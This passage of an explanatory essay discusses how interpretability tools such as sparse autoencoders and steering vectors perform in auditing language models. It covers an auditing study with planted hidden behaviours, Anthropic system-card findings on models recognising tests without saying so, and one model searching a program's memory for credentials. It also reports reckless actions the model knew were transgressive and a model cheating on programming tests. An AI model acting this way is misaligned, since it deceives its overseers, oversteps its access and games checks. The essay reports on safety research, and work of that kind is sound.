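| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The five tools that use its internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from example conversations instead. When the training against confessing was stronger, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them than with chat alone.

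These results count against the tools more than against the information inside the model. Without the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts for the agent, the same three techniques scored about 35%, no better than chat. The internal tools had filters to remove noise, but the agent often failed to use what they found. On a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. A stronger agent might have followed the clue. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, so internal tools could do even worse on a real flaw.

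SAEs did help with one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 15 with the text-completion tool. By Orgad and colleagues' standard, the relevant comparison is between the SAE and the text-completion tool.

### Internal evidence in real assessments

When a developer assesses a new model, nobody has planted the flaws, which makes the test more realistic but means there is no list of known flaws to check the findings against. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes several uses of evidence from the model's internals, mostly on early versions.

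Researchers measured how often a model recognised a test without mentioning it. They removed transcripts in which the scenario itself made the test obvious, then had another model describe the first model's activations in words. They found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model's text didn't mention it. They found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal use. A separate probe agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so the 7.6% is a rough figure.

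Anthropic then subtracted vectors related to test awareness. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Random vectors had smaller effects or no clear effect. Even with this change, the model misbehaved less than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The experiment gave Anthropic a rough estimate of how much the model's good results depended on recognising the test, which reading transcripts could not provide. The possible confound in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment applies here too, and random vectors don't rule it out because they contain nothing about misalignment.

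Anthropic also used SAE features to choose which training transcripts people should read. In one transcript, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model emptied some files, which it couldn't delete because a bug had left it without the right tool. Anyone who read that transcript could have noticed the missing tool, so the feature was useful because it picked out the transcript from a very large number. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring found, so the internal evidence changed some decisions. The system card doesn't compare this monitoring with a monitor that reads only the text.

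Internal evidence was less helpful for explaining why training had made some bad behaviour more common. The researchers struggled to trace the changes to particular features. They sometimes found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases, the kind of simple method the DeepMind team recommends trying first.

In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from internal analyses that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. If that is right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden probably won't be enough, because it already recognises them.

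### Useful but wrong, correct but unused

An experiment on Mythos Preview shows that a fix can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. The model had searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model stopped searching for credentials and worked on the task in ordinary ways. When they amplified it, the model also searched less, because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. An engineer who had tried only suppression would have had a working fix but wrongly concluded that the feature promotes the behaviour, and might later have removed a signal that helps the model refuse.

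A tool's success is strong evidence for the explanation behind it only if the tool would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong. Suppose a steering vector would work 80% of the time if the explanation were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong. Success then multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by only 80/60, or about 1.3. If the vector would work only 10% of the time under a wrong explanation, success multiplies the odds by 8. Successful steering is usually closer to the first case, because many vectors can steer the same behaviour.

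Failure is also ambiguous. The SAE found relevant features in the cheating model, but the agent couldn't make use of them. DeepMind's probing experiment was more informative because the team had predicted that SAE probes would generalize better to new kinds of data, and they mostly didn't.

A correct explanation can also take years to become useful. When researchers described induction heads in 2021 and 2022, the finding didn't improve any product or fix any flaw. According to Orgad and colleagues, it later influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Earlier models of Mamba's type lacked a mechanism for learning from the prompt, and induction heads showed what such a mechanism could look like.
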